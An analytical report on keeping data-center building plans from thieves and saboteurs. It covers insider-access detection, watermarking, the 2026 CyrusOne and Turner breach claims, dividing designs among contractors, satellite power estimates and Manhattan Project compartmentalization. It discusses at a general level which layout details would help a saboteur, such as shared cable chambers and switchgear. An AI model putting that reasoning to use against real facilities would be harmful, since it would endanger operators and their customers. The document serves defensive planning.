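Facade compares what is known about a person, such as their team, projects and meetings, with the people who have previously opened the file, so it does not rely on counting downloads. It represents the person and the file as points in the same mathematical space, and is trained to place them close together if the access is ordinary and far apart if it is not. An employee who opens a file used only by an unrelated team gets a high anomaly score, even if it is the only file they open that day.

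The researchers tested Facade with simulated attacks on Google's own systems. By investigating the ten most suspicious people each day, security staff could find three or four of the 15 attackers. That is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the attackers escaped. The calculation also assumed that investigators would recognize every attacker they investigated.

A construction project would have trouble copying Facade, which learns from billions of events and from meetings and reporting lines within one company. A data-center project brings together dozens of firms that do not share such records. Kantchelian and colleagues also acknowledge that Facade cannot detect a dishonest employee who takes files directly related to their own work, and under strict need-to-know control, those are nearly the only files a person can open. The log entry looks the same whether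 an electrician downloads E-12 to sell it or to wire a panel.

Dividing the design does help in another way, because it lets the owner concentrate on the few people who can open the most sensitive files. If 20 accounts have access to the full one-line diagram, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per account produces an average of one false alarm every five checks. With so few accounts, a person could simply read the log each week and ask about anything odd.

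### Leaks that the owner never sees

A fingerprint can trace a leak only after the information has escaped, and only if the owner obtains a leaked copy. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, describes tracing individual film copies as the main successful use of watermarking in practice. Pirates have to offer a film to the public to profit from it, so a studio can download the copy and read its mark. A spy who steals the plans of a data center, however, has no reason to publish them. The owner may not learn of the theft until an attack, if ever, and even then may have no file to examine.

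Neither watermarks nor access logs record what happens after a download. A log may show that a foreman downloaded drawing E-12 on Tuesday, but not that the foreman copied it to a memory stick on Wednesday or photographed the screen. A visible watermark, or a fingerprint made by moving labels on the drawing, may appear in the photograph, but the owner would need to find the photograph to trace the leak.

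A fingerprint shows whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prove that person leaked it, because someone may have stolen the copy from their laptop. If the owner keeps all the marked copies, a dishonest employee of the owner could also leak one and let a contractor take the blame. The owner can reduce this risk by deleting each marked copy after sending it and keeping only the list of marks. Before accusing anyone, the owner should compare the fingerprint with the access log and ask who else had access to the device.

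### Whether the threat of tracing deters

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools do not need to catch many people to deter leaks. A contractor that builds one data center usually hopes to build the next, so a traced leak could cost it far more than a drawing is worth. If firms believe that the owner can trace copies, they have a reason to supervise their staff.

There is some good evidence that detection changes behavior, though it comes from hospitals. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees who had looked at patient records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. Over the seven-month study, 2 percent of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40 percent of the others. Culbertson's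 company, Protenus, sells software that monitors access to patient records, so it benefits from such results, but the difference is very large.

Vance, Lowry and Eggett's survey study, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, also found that people were less inclined to break access rules when a system made them identifiable and they knew about its logs and audits. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analyzed 303 survey responses from a Taiwanese medical center and found that staff who expected certain and severe punishment were more likely to intend to follow the rules. Both studies measured intentions, which are easier to change than behavior.

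These findings support telling everyone on the project that the owner logs access and marks copies, without explaining how the marks work. They probably apply best to careless or curious people, such as a worker who forwards E-12 to a friend at another firm. Almost all the repeat offenses in the hospital study involved the same patient as before, which suggests personal curiosity. None of these studies tested whether the threat of tracing stops a firm from selling a drawing.

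When someone considers selling drawings, the chance of being caught matters as much as the penalty. Suppose a subcontractor expects to earn $300,000 from the owner's next project and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the owner would trace a leak. The expected loss is $30,000, so selling for $50,000 would be profitable, at least if the subcontractor ignores legal penalties and its reputation with other customers. A spy who took a job at the subcontractor to get the drawings has even less to lose, because the lost work would hurt the employer, and the spy may have left by then.

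## What two 2026 thefts show about stored building plans

In the summer of 2026, two extortion groups claimed to have stolen large collections of building documents, one from CyrusOne, which runs data centers, and the other from Turner Construction, which builds them. A spy would keep such a theft quiet, but an extortion group tells the victim what it has taken and demands money not to publish it. Both groups had an interest in making the thefts sound as damaging as possible, so their claims should be kept separate from what the companies and outsiders have confirmed.

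### CyrusOne

CyrusOne operates around 50 data centers, and its reported customers include Microsoft, Meta and IBM, according to *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Hit by $13 Million Extortion Demand*. On August 20, 2026, a group called ShinyHunters added an unnamed victim to its website with a "final warning". Three days later the group named CyrusOne, demanded $13 million and gave the company another 24 hours.

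Ransomware.live's *CyrusOne, LLC* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks these groups, reproduces the claim. ShinyHunters wrote that it held 12.9 million records from the customer database Salesforce and 645 gigabytes of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. According to the group, the 288,729 SharePoint files included:

- floor plans, site schematics, electrical one-line diagrams and security system drawings
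- inventories of physical keys and audits of contractors' badges
- security policies and procedures for running critical equipment
- signed contracts, leases and nondisclosure agreements
- a spreadsheet named "PasswordList"

TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reported on August 26 that CyrusOne had not commented. The deadline had passed by then, but ShinyHunters had released neither samples nor the full collection. CyrusOne seems to have made no public statement since.

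The group later published data. *CyrusOne Data Breach*, a page on Have I Been Pwned, which lets people check whether a leak includes their email address, counts about 373,000 addresses of users, sales leads and employees. Most of the data is business contact information, but it also includes support tickets and "other information related to the organisation's operations".

That description does not mention floor plans. This is only weak evidence that the plans stayed private, because the service catalogs personal data and has little reason to list drawings. SOCRadar's *CyrusOne, LLC. Ransomware Attack* (2026) also marks the data as leaked but does not describe it. ShinyHunters probably did steal something from CyrusOne, but it is unclear whether the group had the drawings or released them.

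The group's record makes the claim more credible. SOCRadar lists 112 victims since January 2026 and marks the data of 59 as leaked. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI also ties the group to at least $70 million in extortion payments. Dutch police have since arrested one suspect, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in October that a teenager in Jordan, suspected of leading the group, was in detention and reportedly cooperating with the FBI. But arrests do not recover copies that other people have already downloaded.

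Plans of these buildings would be valuable to a saboteur. Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025) describes a CyrusOne facility in Aurora, Illinois, that handles trillions of dollars in trading volume a day. The facility went down for ten hours in November 2025, nine months before the extortion demand. Data-center operators are expected to keep services running 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so the outage exceeded the total downtime allowed in a century.

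### Turner Construction

Turner is the largest general contractor in the United States. Bisnow's *Turner Construction Hit With Cyberattack, Hackers Claim Leaks Of Military Info, NDAs* (2026) puts its backlog at $44.3 billion. More than a third of that, roughly $15 billion, comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Turner also builds data centers through an Irish subsidiary, Dornan Engineering, which broke ground on one in July as general contractor, according to Construction Dive.

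Turner has confirmed that someone had unauthorized access to its systems from July 2 to July 15, 2026. On July 27 it found that the intruder had reached files containing personal information, and on August 18 it notified the people affected. The files held Social Security numbers, salaries, bank account details and some passport numbers. Bisnow's counts for four states total 13,462 people. The national total is probably higher, but Turner has not disclosed it, according to *Turner Construction Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Emery Reddy.

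Only the thieves have said that building documents were taken. A ransomware group called Payout Kings (Payouts King in some reports) says it took 27.2 terabytes, including engineering documents, military project files, contracts and nondisclosure agreements. It also claims to have documents covered by US export controls on military technology. Turner told Construction Dive that it "does not comment on claims made by criminal organizations". It added that it was notifying "individuals and other parties as necessary", but did not say whom, so these could include building owners. It is unclear whether the group has released any of the files.

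If the claim is true, the thieves copied an average of about 1.9 terabytes a day for two weeks, or 22 megabytes a second. That much traffic should trigger an alert on large downloads, although a contractor that sends building models to hundreds of sites also has a lot of ordinary traffic.

The claimed volume is about 42 times the size of the SharePoint files in the CyrusOne claim, but the difference in size is weak evidence of which theft was more dangerous. Site photographs and laser scans can fill terabytes, while a one-line diagram may take up only a few megabytes.

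| | CyrusOne | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Operates data centers | Builds them for many owners |
| Confirmed by the company | Nothing in public, as far as is known | Access from July 2 to 15, and exposure of personal data |
| Reported by outsiders | Publication of contact data, support tickets and some operational information | Notices to 13,462 people in four states |
| Claimed by the thieves | 645 GB of SharePoint files, including floor plans, diagrams and key inventories | 27.2 TB, including engineering and military project files |
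| Release of building plans | Not established | Not established |

### What dividing the design would have changed

If the thieves told the truth in both cases, dividing the design among contractors would not have protected CyrusOne. An operator needs the as-built drawings of every system to run and repair its buildings, so even if each contractor had received only its own package, the operator would have combined the packages at handover.

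An operator's files can also reveal more than the design team's. Under the two-hall site's access matrix, no outside firm can see the full list of tenants and equipment. The collection that ShinyHunters described held contracts and building plans together. TechRadar quotes researchers who compare this to "a customer list overlaid on a building map". Someone who also had the key inventories and badge audits could work out which doors lead to a particular customer's computers and who can open them.

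Dividing the drawings would have helped more at Turner, but only if the owners had arranged it before sending them. Under the example matrix, a thief who broke into the general contractor's servers would still find the complete power and cooling design, which is most of what a saboteur wants, but not the full camera layout or tenant list.

A contractor's servers also combine drawings from many owners, and no single owner can see or control the whole collection. If 30 owners each reasonably decide that the contractor needs the power drawings for one building, a single break-in exposes the drawings for all 30. That collection is worth much more than any one set to an attacker who wants to disrupt a region and not just one company.

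A rough calculation shows how much a central store limits the benefit of dividing a design. Suppose the owner of the two-hall site and its eight firms each have a 5 percent chance of a serious theft in any year, independently of one another. If all nine hold the complete design, the chance that a thief gets at least one complete copy is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. If only the owner holds it, the chance falls to 5 percent. If the general contractor's nearly complete set also counts, the chance is about 10 percent.

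That is a large improvement, but splitting the packages further cannot bring the risk below the owner's own 5 percent. The owner has to lower that figure by protecting its own files. A shared cloud platform has a similar limit, because a thief who takes over an administrator's account can open every folder.

An owner can apply need-to-know to its own staff too. A technician who repairs chillers at one site has no use for the drawings of another site, and the person who manages the keys doesn't need the one-line diagram. If the two-hall site's owner kept drawings, key records and customer contracts in three systems with different administrators, a thief would need three break-ins to link a customer to a room and a key. Setting permissions would take considerable work in a collection like the one ShinyHunters described, which had 60,513 folders. Separating the systems first would be easier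 than correcting permissions on tens of thousands of folders later.

### Why a layout cannot be reset

A company can change a stolen password within hours, which makes the stolen copy useless. But researchers quoted by TechRadar said "You can't patch a building", and *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Hit by $13 Million Extortion Demand* reports that changing locks and redesigning access zones at many sites can take months and cost a great deal.

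Locks are among the easier things to change. If each of 50 sites had 200 keyed locks and a locksmith could change 20 a day, ten locksmiths would need ten weeks. Owners can also move some cameras and change the guards' routes. But the switchgear, generator yard, cooling pipes and cable trenches stay where they are unless the owner rebuilds part of the site, probably while customers are using it.

A stolen layout also stays accurate for a long time, so anyone who keeps it can wait for a reason to use it. The computers in a hall may be gone in several years, but a trench dug in 2026 could still carry the same cables in 2046.

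Paying the thieves does not solve this. ShinyHunters offered to delete the stolen data for $13 million, but CyrusOne could not have checked that every copy was gone. It could have changed the passwords without paying, but for the drawings, it would have had only the thieves' promise to delete them.

An owner can sometimes correct the weakness that a stolen plan reveals. If thieves learn from a site plan that the two-hall site's fiber-optic cables share a chamber near the gate, the owner can move one cable to a new route, which makes the plan wrong about its most important detail. Until that work is finished, the owner can lock the chamber's cover and put a sensor under it.

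To decide what to change in a building after a theft, the owner has to know which drawings the thieves took. Finding out can be slow when the stolen collection is large. Turner was still reviewing the files in late August, more than five weeks after the intruder's access ended. An owner whose building was among them could have spent those weeks not knowing whether to move a cable. A list of each project's sensitive drawings, stored separately from the drawings, would shorten the wait, and owners can require their contractors to keep one.

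### Old project files: delete, archive or encrypt

Since a stolen layout is so hard to replace, it makes sense to keep fewer layouts within a thief's reach. The risk grows the longer a file stays on a connected server. With the same 5 percent yearly chance of theft, a file has about a 10 percent chance of being stolen over two years and a 64 percent chance over 20 years. Construction firms may keep files that long simply because storage is cheap and nobody has the job of deleting them.

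It is best to delete anything that nobody will need again. A finished project usually leaves many superseded drafts, copies made for bidders and exports for clash checks, and these can describe the building almost as well as the final set. The contractor can delete most of them at handover. It may need to keep the final drawings longer, but it can set a deletion date when the project ends and postpone it only for a particular dispute. The contract's return terms can require this.

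The deletion date should cover backups too. If the firm keeps backups for a year, a deleted drawing survives for another year, possibly on a system the same intruder can reach.

The Turner breach affected more people because the company had kept old records. According to Emery Reddy, the notices went to former employees and contractors as well as current ones. Turner may have had to keep some of those records for tax or legal reasons, but people who no longer worked there were still at risk. Owners of finished buildings face a similar risk when their old contractor keeps the plans.

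Some plans are too useful to delete but not needed from day to day. A firm can copy these to disks or tapes, disconnect them from every network and lock them in a safe. An intruder on the network cannot reach them there. The firm should keep two copies in different places and test them regularly, because old disks fail. When an engineer needs a drawing, an archivist can retrieve it without reconnecting the whole archive. The main drawback is delay, perhaps a day for each request.

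Files in current use have to stay online, but encrypting each project with its own key can help protect them. Ordinary disk encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but a running server decrypts its files for any account with permission to open them, including one that a thief has taken over. With per-project encryption, the server holds only encrypted files. A separate system releases each project's key to the people who work on it, and their own computers decrypt the drawings. A thief who copies the whole server can't read the files without also obtaining the keys.

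How well encryption protects the drawings depends on where the firm keeps the keys. If the CyrusOne files really included a list of passwords beside the drawings, encryption with keys from that list would have helped little. The firm also needs a backup of each key, because losing the only copy would make the as-built drawings unreadable. Once a project's files are no longer needed, the firm can destroy every copy of the key, which makes the encrypted files unreadable even in forgotten backups. Destroying the key does not affect a drawing that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

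A contractor can combine all three methods. Suppose it has files from 120 projects, of which 20 are under construction, 60 are finished but still open to claims, and 40 are older. It deletes the files from the older projects, moves those from the finished projects to an offline archive, and encrypts each active project with a separate key. A thief who takes over the account of an engineer working on two active projects can then read the plans for those two projects instead of all 120.

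An operator has less freedom, because it needs the as-built drawings for as long as it runs the building. It can still delete the contractors' drafts, encrypt each site separately and take the most sensitive drawings offline. The full one-line diagram is harder to handle, because engineers seldom open it but need it immediately during a power failure, when the computer that stores it may also be down. A numbered paper copy in a locked cabinet in the control room would serve them better than a file on SharePoint, and a thief would have to enter the building to get it.

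## Whether the full layout can be kept from any single contractor

Several parties to a building project normally see nearly all of its design: the architect, the general contractor, whoever combines the models, the commissioning firm, the code and fire officials, and sometimes the insurer. If even one of them has to hold everything, a thief who breaks into that party's office gets the full layout, however carefully the owner divides the design among the others.

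### Who has to see everything

An architect needs to know the size and fire rating of each system's rooms and the routes out of the building, but doesn't need the full one-line diagram or a list of tenants. However, under the model code that most American states and cities follow, an official can require the owner to name one licensed professional to review everyone's drawings and check that they are compatible. The architect usually does this job, although an owner with a licensed engineer on staff could often name that employee instead.

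Engineers' legal responsibility for their drawings limits what an owner can hide from them. A licensed engineer may seal only drawings that they prepared or closely supervised, and sealing a drawing makes them professionally responsible for it. An engineer cannot responsibly choose a circuit breaker, for example, without knowing the largest current that a short circuit could send through it, which depends on transformers and generators elsewhere in the building. If one engineer designs the supply inside Hall A of the two-hall site and another designs the main switchgear, the switchgear engineer can give the Hall A engineer that current as a single number. But the engineer who designs the point where all the supplies meet will understand the power system no matter what the owner deletes from the drawings.

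The general contractor must know what is arriving, how much space it takes and what could injure workers. British law, for instance, makes a principal contractor responsible for coordinating safety on sites with more than one contractor. To do that, the contractor needs to know about live cables and heavy lifts, but not which tenant a circuit supplies. The contractor can also do without the full power and cooling drawings if the owner takes responsibility for those trades.

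The model coordinator, who combines the models and runs the clash check, can also be one of the owner's employees.

Commissioning is harder to take away from an outside firm because some faults appear only when the systems run together. Suppose the batteries on the two-hall site keep the computers running until the generators start, but the chillers then take eight minutes to restart and the halls overheat after five. The power and cooling systems could each pass their own tests. The owner could hire separate testers for power and cooling, but someone on its own staff would have to understand both systems well enough to notice that the halls would overheat before the chillers restarted.

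Code officials have the clearest legal claim to drawings. They need to check exits, fire-resistant walls, alarms and electrical safety, and they often want to know the number and type of batteries in a room. They have no general need for camera views or cable routes. Firefighters need less information, but they need it within minutes, including the locations of entrances, hydrants, fuel tanks, battery rooms and the switches that cut the power. The owner could keep a short plan at the gate, in a locked box that the fire department can open. The switch locations would also help a saboteur, but hiding them from firefighters could lead to deaths, so it is better to guard the switches.

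An insurer wants to know the largest loss that one event could cause, which is close to what a saboteur wants to know. In many countries, an owner who conceals a fact that matters to the risk can lose its coverage, so it has to disclose a fuel tank that all the generators share. The insurer's engineer can still study the diagram in a supervised reading room and leave with an estimate of the loss but no copy of the diagram.

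None of these parties therefore needs to hold all six types of information in the access matrix, though the owner or at least a few of its engineers do.

### The fewest recipients who hold everything

One way to measure a split is to count the fewest recipients who would have to combine their files to get everything. On the two-hall site, that number is one before the split, because each of the eight firms has all six types of information in full.

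After the split, no group of outsiders has all six types of information in full, because only the owner has the complete list of tenants and equipment. Three outside recipients are enough to assemble the other five types. Two of them must be the network firm and the security firm, since no other outsider has full information on those systems. The security firm also has full information on the site and structure. The third can be the general contractor, the commissioning firm or the code officials, each of whom has full power and cooling information.

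If the owner coordinates the models and hires the trades itself, the general contractor no longer needs full power and cooling drawings. But the count stays at three, because the commissioning firm can take the contractor's place in the count. It rises only when the owner also directs the combined tests and gives each testing firm only one system. The table shows the count for the five types other than tenant and equipment identity.

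| Arrangement | Fewest recipients, including officials | Fewest contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 1 | 1 |
| After the split | 3 | 3 |
| The owner also coordinates the models and hires the trades | 3 | 3 |
| The owner also directs the combined tests | 3 | 4 |
| Officials also keep only the power and cooling details they must check | 4 | 4 |

The four in the last row are the network, security, electrical and cooling firms. The count treats them as independent, so the owner should check who owns them. If the network and security firms have the same parent company and share its servers, a thief needs one fewer break-in.

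The protection gained by making an attacker break into more firms depends on the attacker. Assuming each attempt is independent, an ordinary thief with a 5 percent chance of breaking into any one firm has a 1 in 8,000 chance of breaking into three particular firms. For a state-backed attacker with a 50 percent chance at each firm, the chance is 1 in 8, and requiring a fourth firm only reduces it to 1 in 16.

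The count is also of little use for judging the risk from attackers who do not need the full layout. A saboteur may need to know only the power system, which the electrical firm knows in full under every arrangement in the table. Hiring a different electrical firm for each hall helps, but whoever designs the shared switchgear still knows how the halls connect. The count also leaves out the "part" entries in the matrix, and partial knowledge can be enough to work out much of the rest.

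### What people can work out without the drawings

Cooling equipment reveals a data center's power use even to people who have never seen its drawings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates the power from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and estimate each unit's capacity from features such as the size and number of its fans. They then use two formulas:

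Computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by the capacity available to its computers.

The estimates can be very accurate. Epoch AI used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for one building at Google's data center in Omaha, based on the building's seven cooling towers with two fans each. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same figure. Where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. They had used some of this reference data to adjust the model, which partly explains the match.

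Contractors can estimate the number of AI chips from the site's power. The cooling contractor on the two-hall site knows from its load list that the site needs 15 megawatts. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for data centers that do not belong to a hyperscaler, which leaves about 10.7 megawatts for the computers. If each chip draws one kilowatt, and the rest of the computing equipment raises that to 1.74 kilowatts per chip, the site has room for about 6,200 chips. The access matrix gives this contractor only part of the power and equipment information, yet it can estimate the site's power and chip count, two of the figures the owner most wants to hide.

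Outsiders can see much of the exterior too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the main halls, substations, backup generators, fences and entrances among the features analysts can identify. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the large chillers are hard to hide. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

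Public records can reveal some of what an owner withholds from contractors. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. According to Epoch AI, applications often include the number of buildings, the address and the owner, and sometimes include blueprints. An owner that has removed a site plan from every contractor's package should therefore check what its environmental consultant sent to the government.

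The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellites cannot directly observe chips or other indoor hardware, and that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A contractor who had worked on the site would not have made that mistake, so even a little inside information can make public images much more useful.

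Workers can also see parts of the building that are missing from their drawings. An electrician with no cooling drawings may still pass the chillers every day. A site supervisor who walks through both halls for a year will probably know the layout better than someone who stole half the sheets. Escorts and locked areas help, but the owner cannot escort several hundred workers through an unfinished building all day.

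An engineer may also leave the electrical firm for the cooling firm halfway through the project and so know about both systems, although neither firm has broken a rule. The owner can ask firms to report such moves and can keep the engineer off the cooling package, but the engineer will still remember the electrical work. Contract terms that stop people from changing jobs would be hard to enforce in many places and unfair to most of the workers affected.

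### One design at many sites

Repeating a design makes all of these problems worse. When researchers at Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area and confirmed their findings by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. Someone with the interior drawings of one building could make a good guess about the interior of the other.

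Suppose an owner uses the two-hall design at ten sites. If one electrical firm works on all ten, it knows every site's power system. Hiring a different firm for each site limits each firm to one site, but every firm still has most of the common design. If each firm has a 5 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves get the design from at least one of the ten is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

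Rotating firms between roles is particularly risky when sites share a design. A firm that installs the power system at the first site and the cooling at the second has full information on both systems, even though each site's access matrix looks correct. The owner should therefore keep one matrix for the shared design and check it before hiring a firm for a different role. Keeping each firm in the same role would also keep the information divided, but the owner would have fewer bidders and less leverage on price.

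The owner can also vary details between sites that cost little to change, such as where the fiber cables enter, which suite holds the model weights and where the cameras are. Varying the switchgear or the cooling would cost much more, because owners repeat designs partly to buy identical equipment and train staff once. A leak at one site will probably still reveal those systems at the others.

### The K-25 plant

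The United States tried to divide knowledge of a much larger building during the Manhattan Project, its secret Second World War program to build an atomic bomb. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the type of uranium needed for a bomb by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. According to Wikipedia's *K-25*, it was the largest building in the world when built in 1944, with more than five million square feet of floor space.

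The Manhattan District, the Army unit in charge of the Manhattan Project, insisted on breaking up the blueprints of its production plants so that no one learned more about the project than necessary. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* adds that the District told equipment makers not to manufacture and assemble an item in the same place, and told plant managers to divide their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant made.

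Yet one contractor appears to have held the whole design of the K-25 plant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, hired the engineering company Kellex to design it. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves agrees that Percival Keith, who led the work at Kellex, had complete authority over the engineering when Groves was not there. The Manhattan District's official history of K-25 relied heavily on a Kellex report about the plant's design and development. The government divided nearly everything else, but it seems to have found it necessary, or at least much easier, to let one firm see how the plant fitted together.

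That firm employed a Soviet spy. According to the Nuclear Museum, Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, joined Kellex in November 1943 and passed structural designs and blueprints of the Oak Ridge facility to the KGB. His job gave him no direct access to the scientific data gathered there. The KGB urged him to transfer permanently to Oak Ridge, but he refused, partly because he did not want to risk his investment in a holiday resort in upstate New York. Dividing the work between jobs limited what one spy could steal, but it did not protect the blueprints.

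The KGB could get the missing part from another source. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that the physicist Klaus Fuchs began meeting a KGB courier in February 1944 while working on gaseous diffusion in New York. McNutt was put in touch with the KGB that same month, so the agency then had one source on the process and another on the building. Fuchs later moved to the Los Alamos laboratory and worked on the plutonium bomb, taking what he knew from one compartment into another.

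Compartments also did not prevent sabotage on the site. During construction, somebody drove nails into the underground cables that connected K-25 to its power plant. Anyone who worked near the cables could see them without a drawing. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that investigators never found those responsible but strongly suspected disgruntled employees. Groves, who recalled only one nail, said that it caused no trouble because engineers found it when they tested the lines.

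Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He believed that need-to-know also made people more efficient by keeping them from satisfying their curiosity about other people's work. In his favor, American investigators found no German or Japanese espionage against the Manhattan Project during the war. But leaks were numerous. More than 1,500 were investigated, though many may have concerned careless talk (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*).

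The physicist Leo Szilard thought the policy had badly delayed the work. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) complained that a ban on free discussion from the fall of 1940 had cut off his group at Columbia University from the group studying how to separate uranium. His group had made the relevant measurements but did not realize that separated uranium could make a small bomb. British physicists who were free to discuss both subjects saw this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard later testified to Congress that without compartments "we could have had it eighteen months earlier".

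Szilard also called K-25's process clumsy, gave the plant no more than an even chance of success, and argued that scientists with more information would probably have invented a better method. The plant did work, and Groves recalled that some of the uranium for the first uranium bomb had passed through it. Szilard was too pessimistic about K-25, but the plant's success doesn't show whether freer discussion would have produced something faster.

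Szilard's strongest evidence concerns research, where nobody knows in advance who will have the important idea. Most data-center contractors install equipment that already exists, so dividing their drawings should prevent fewer inventions. But nobody knows in advance who will notice an error, either, and separate crews would miss the chamber that both fiber routes share. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, warns that secret technical work gets weaker review, so people are more likely to overlook mistakes and follow dead ends.

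The Manhattan Project had a partial remedy for this. In June 1943, Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed in detail on what information the two laboratories could exchange, which people could exchange it, and how. An owner could write a similar agreement for each pair of firms whose systems meet. The electrical and cooling engineers could then discuss restart times directly instead of sending every question through the owner's security manager.

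### How far to rely on secrecy

A supporter of full separation can argue that no contractor has a legal duty or a practical need to hold everything. The owner can employ the few engineers who must see the whole, and a spy would then have to penetrate at least three or four organizations. A modern owner can also prepare the packages with software, whereas the Manhattan District had to cut up paper blueprints during a war. Kellex is weaker evidence against this view than it first appears, because Groves needed a firm that could quickly invent a new kind of plant. The owner of the two-hall site could buy standard equipment and take more time.

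But this plan needs an owner with the skills of a general contractor, a design coordinator and a commissioning manager. A large technology company that builds constantly could keep such a team busy. A company building its first data center would have to hire the team from outside, perhaps through a consulting firm, which would then be the single contractor that sees the full layout.

Others would say owners should not rely on a secret layout at all. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, an owner should assume attackers already have the plans and spend money on stronger doors, separate power routes and guards. More people could then review the design for mistakes. Quist quotes a line from a 1946 report on American wartime science: "the best security lies in speed,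 in achievement, rather than in secrecy".

This view is strongest when the owner can fix the weakness. Suppose ten underground chambers around the two-hall site look alike and both fiber cables pass through one of them. If a saboteur can open only one chamber, having the plan raises the chance of cutting both cables from 1 in 10 to certainty. If the owner moves one cable to a different chamber, the saboteur cannot cut both, even with the plan.

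An owner can design a building as if its plans will leak and still avoid handing them out. Ciphers are an imperfect comparison, because an owner cannot replace a leaked layout the way a cryptographer replaces a leaked key. Every site also has some weaknesses that would cost too much to remove. For those, it is worth some effort to keep the 1 in 10 chance from becoming a certainty, especially when the owner only has to leave a sheet out of a package.

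The third view is that owners should separate only the most sensitive rooms and accept that contractors will know the rest. The satellite images and the cooling estimates support this view because they show that much of the effort to hide the whole site would be wasted. Fewer people also need to work in a small area, so the owner can check them more carefully. Whether this works depends on how much the ordinary builders have to know about the rooms they leave unfinished.

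### An ordinary shell and a late fit-out

Suppose the owner of the two-hall site wants a suite in Hall B for the model weights. Ordinary firms build three identical suites, each with walls, doors, capped water pipes, empty cable conduits and a one-megawatt power supply. The commissioning firm tests all three with load banks, which are heaters that draw as much power as the computers would. After those firms leave the hall, a vetted team of 12 installs the racks, network, cameras and door controls in one suite.

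The ordinary firms know where the suites are, how large they are and how much power and cooling each can use. They do not know which one will hold the weights, what computers it will contain, where its cameras point or how its network connects to the rest of the building. This almost completely hides three of the six types of information about the suite: network, security, and tenant and equipment identity. The Manhattan District's rule against making and assembling equipment in one place worked similarly.

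The vetted team, however, knows all six types for that suite. If its members work for a contractor, that contractor knows the whole room's layout, so the owner should use its own employees if it can. Team members should be able to talk freely with each other, because 12 people working in one room can hardly keep its layout from each other. Los Alamos took much the same approach with its leading scientists. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific discussions, which the Nuclear Museum describes as openness "inside the fence".

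This method suits a room better than a building because a building takes far more hours of work. If fitting out the suite takes 6,000 hours, a team of 12 people who each work 2,000 hours a year will finish in three months. If the whole data center takes 400,000 hours, the same team would need almost 17 years. The owner could vet several hundred people instead, but then a large workforce would again know the building.

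The shielding that Thiergart and colleagues want around the weights is a more serious obstacle, because builders who install it in only one suite will know which one matters. The owner could shield all three suites, or have the vetted team assemble a prefabricated enclosure inside a plain room. The enclosure would still need a strong enough floor and enough space around it, so the structural engineer would have to design all three suites to accommodate one.

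Identical suites can be expensive. Epoch AI estimates construction costs, excluding the computers, at $12 million per megawatt of computer power. At that rate, two empty one-megawatt spare suites would cost about $24 million. The owner could recover much of this by filling them with ordinary servers, which would also make them more convincing.

Some outsiders will still have to enter the finished suite. Fire inspectors may need to check the alarms and exits, and a specialist may have to repair a cooling unit years later. The owner can escort them and cover the equipment labels. Once the building opens, the owner will find it harder to hide which suite is important, because employees will notice an extra guard at one door. The cameras and network connections inside can remain secret for longer.

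The method therefore protects the inside of a room quite well against someone who wants to steal the weights. It does much less against someone who wants to shut down the computers, because the suite depends on switchgear, generators and chillers that ordinary firms installed outside it.
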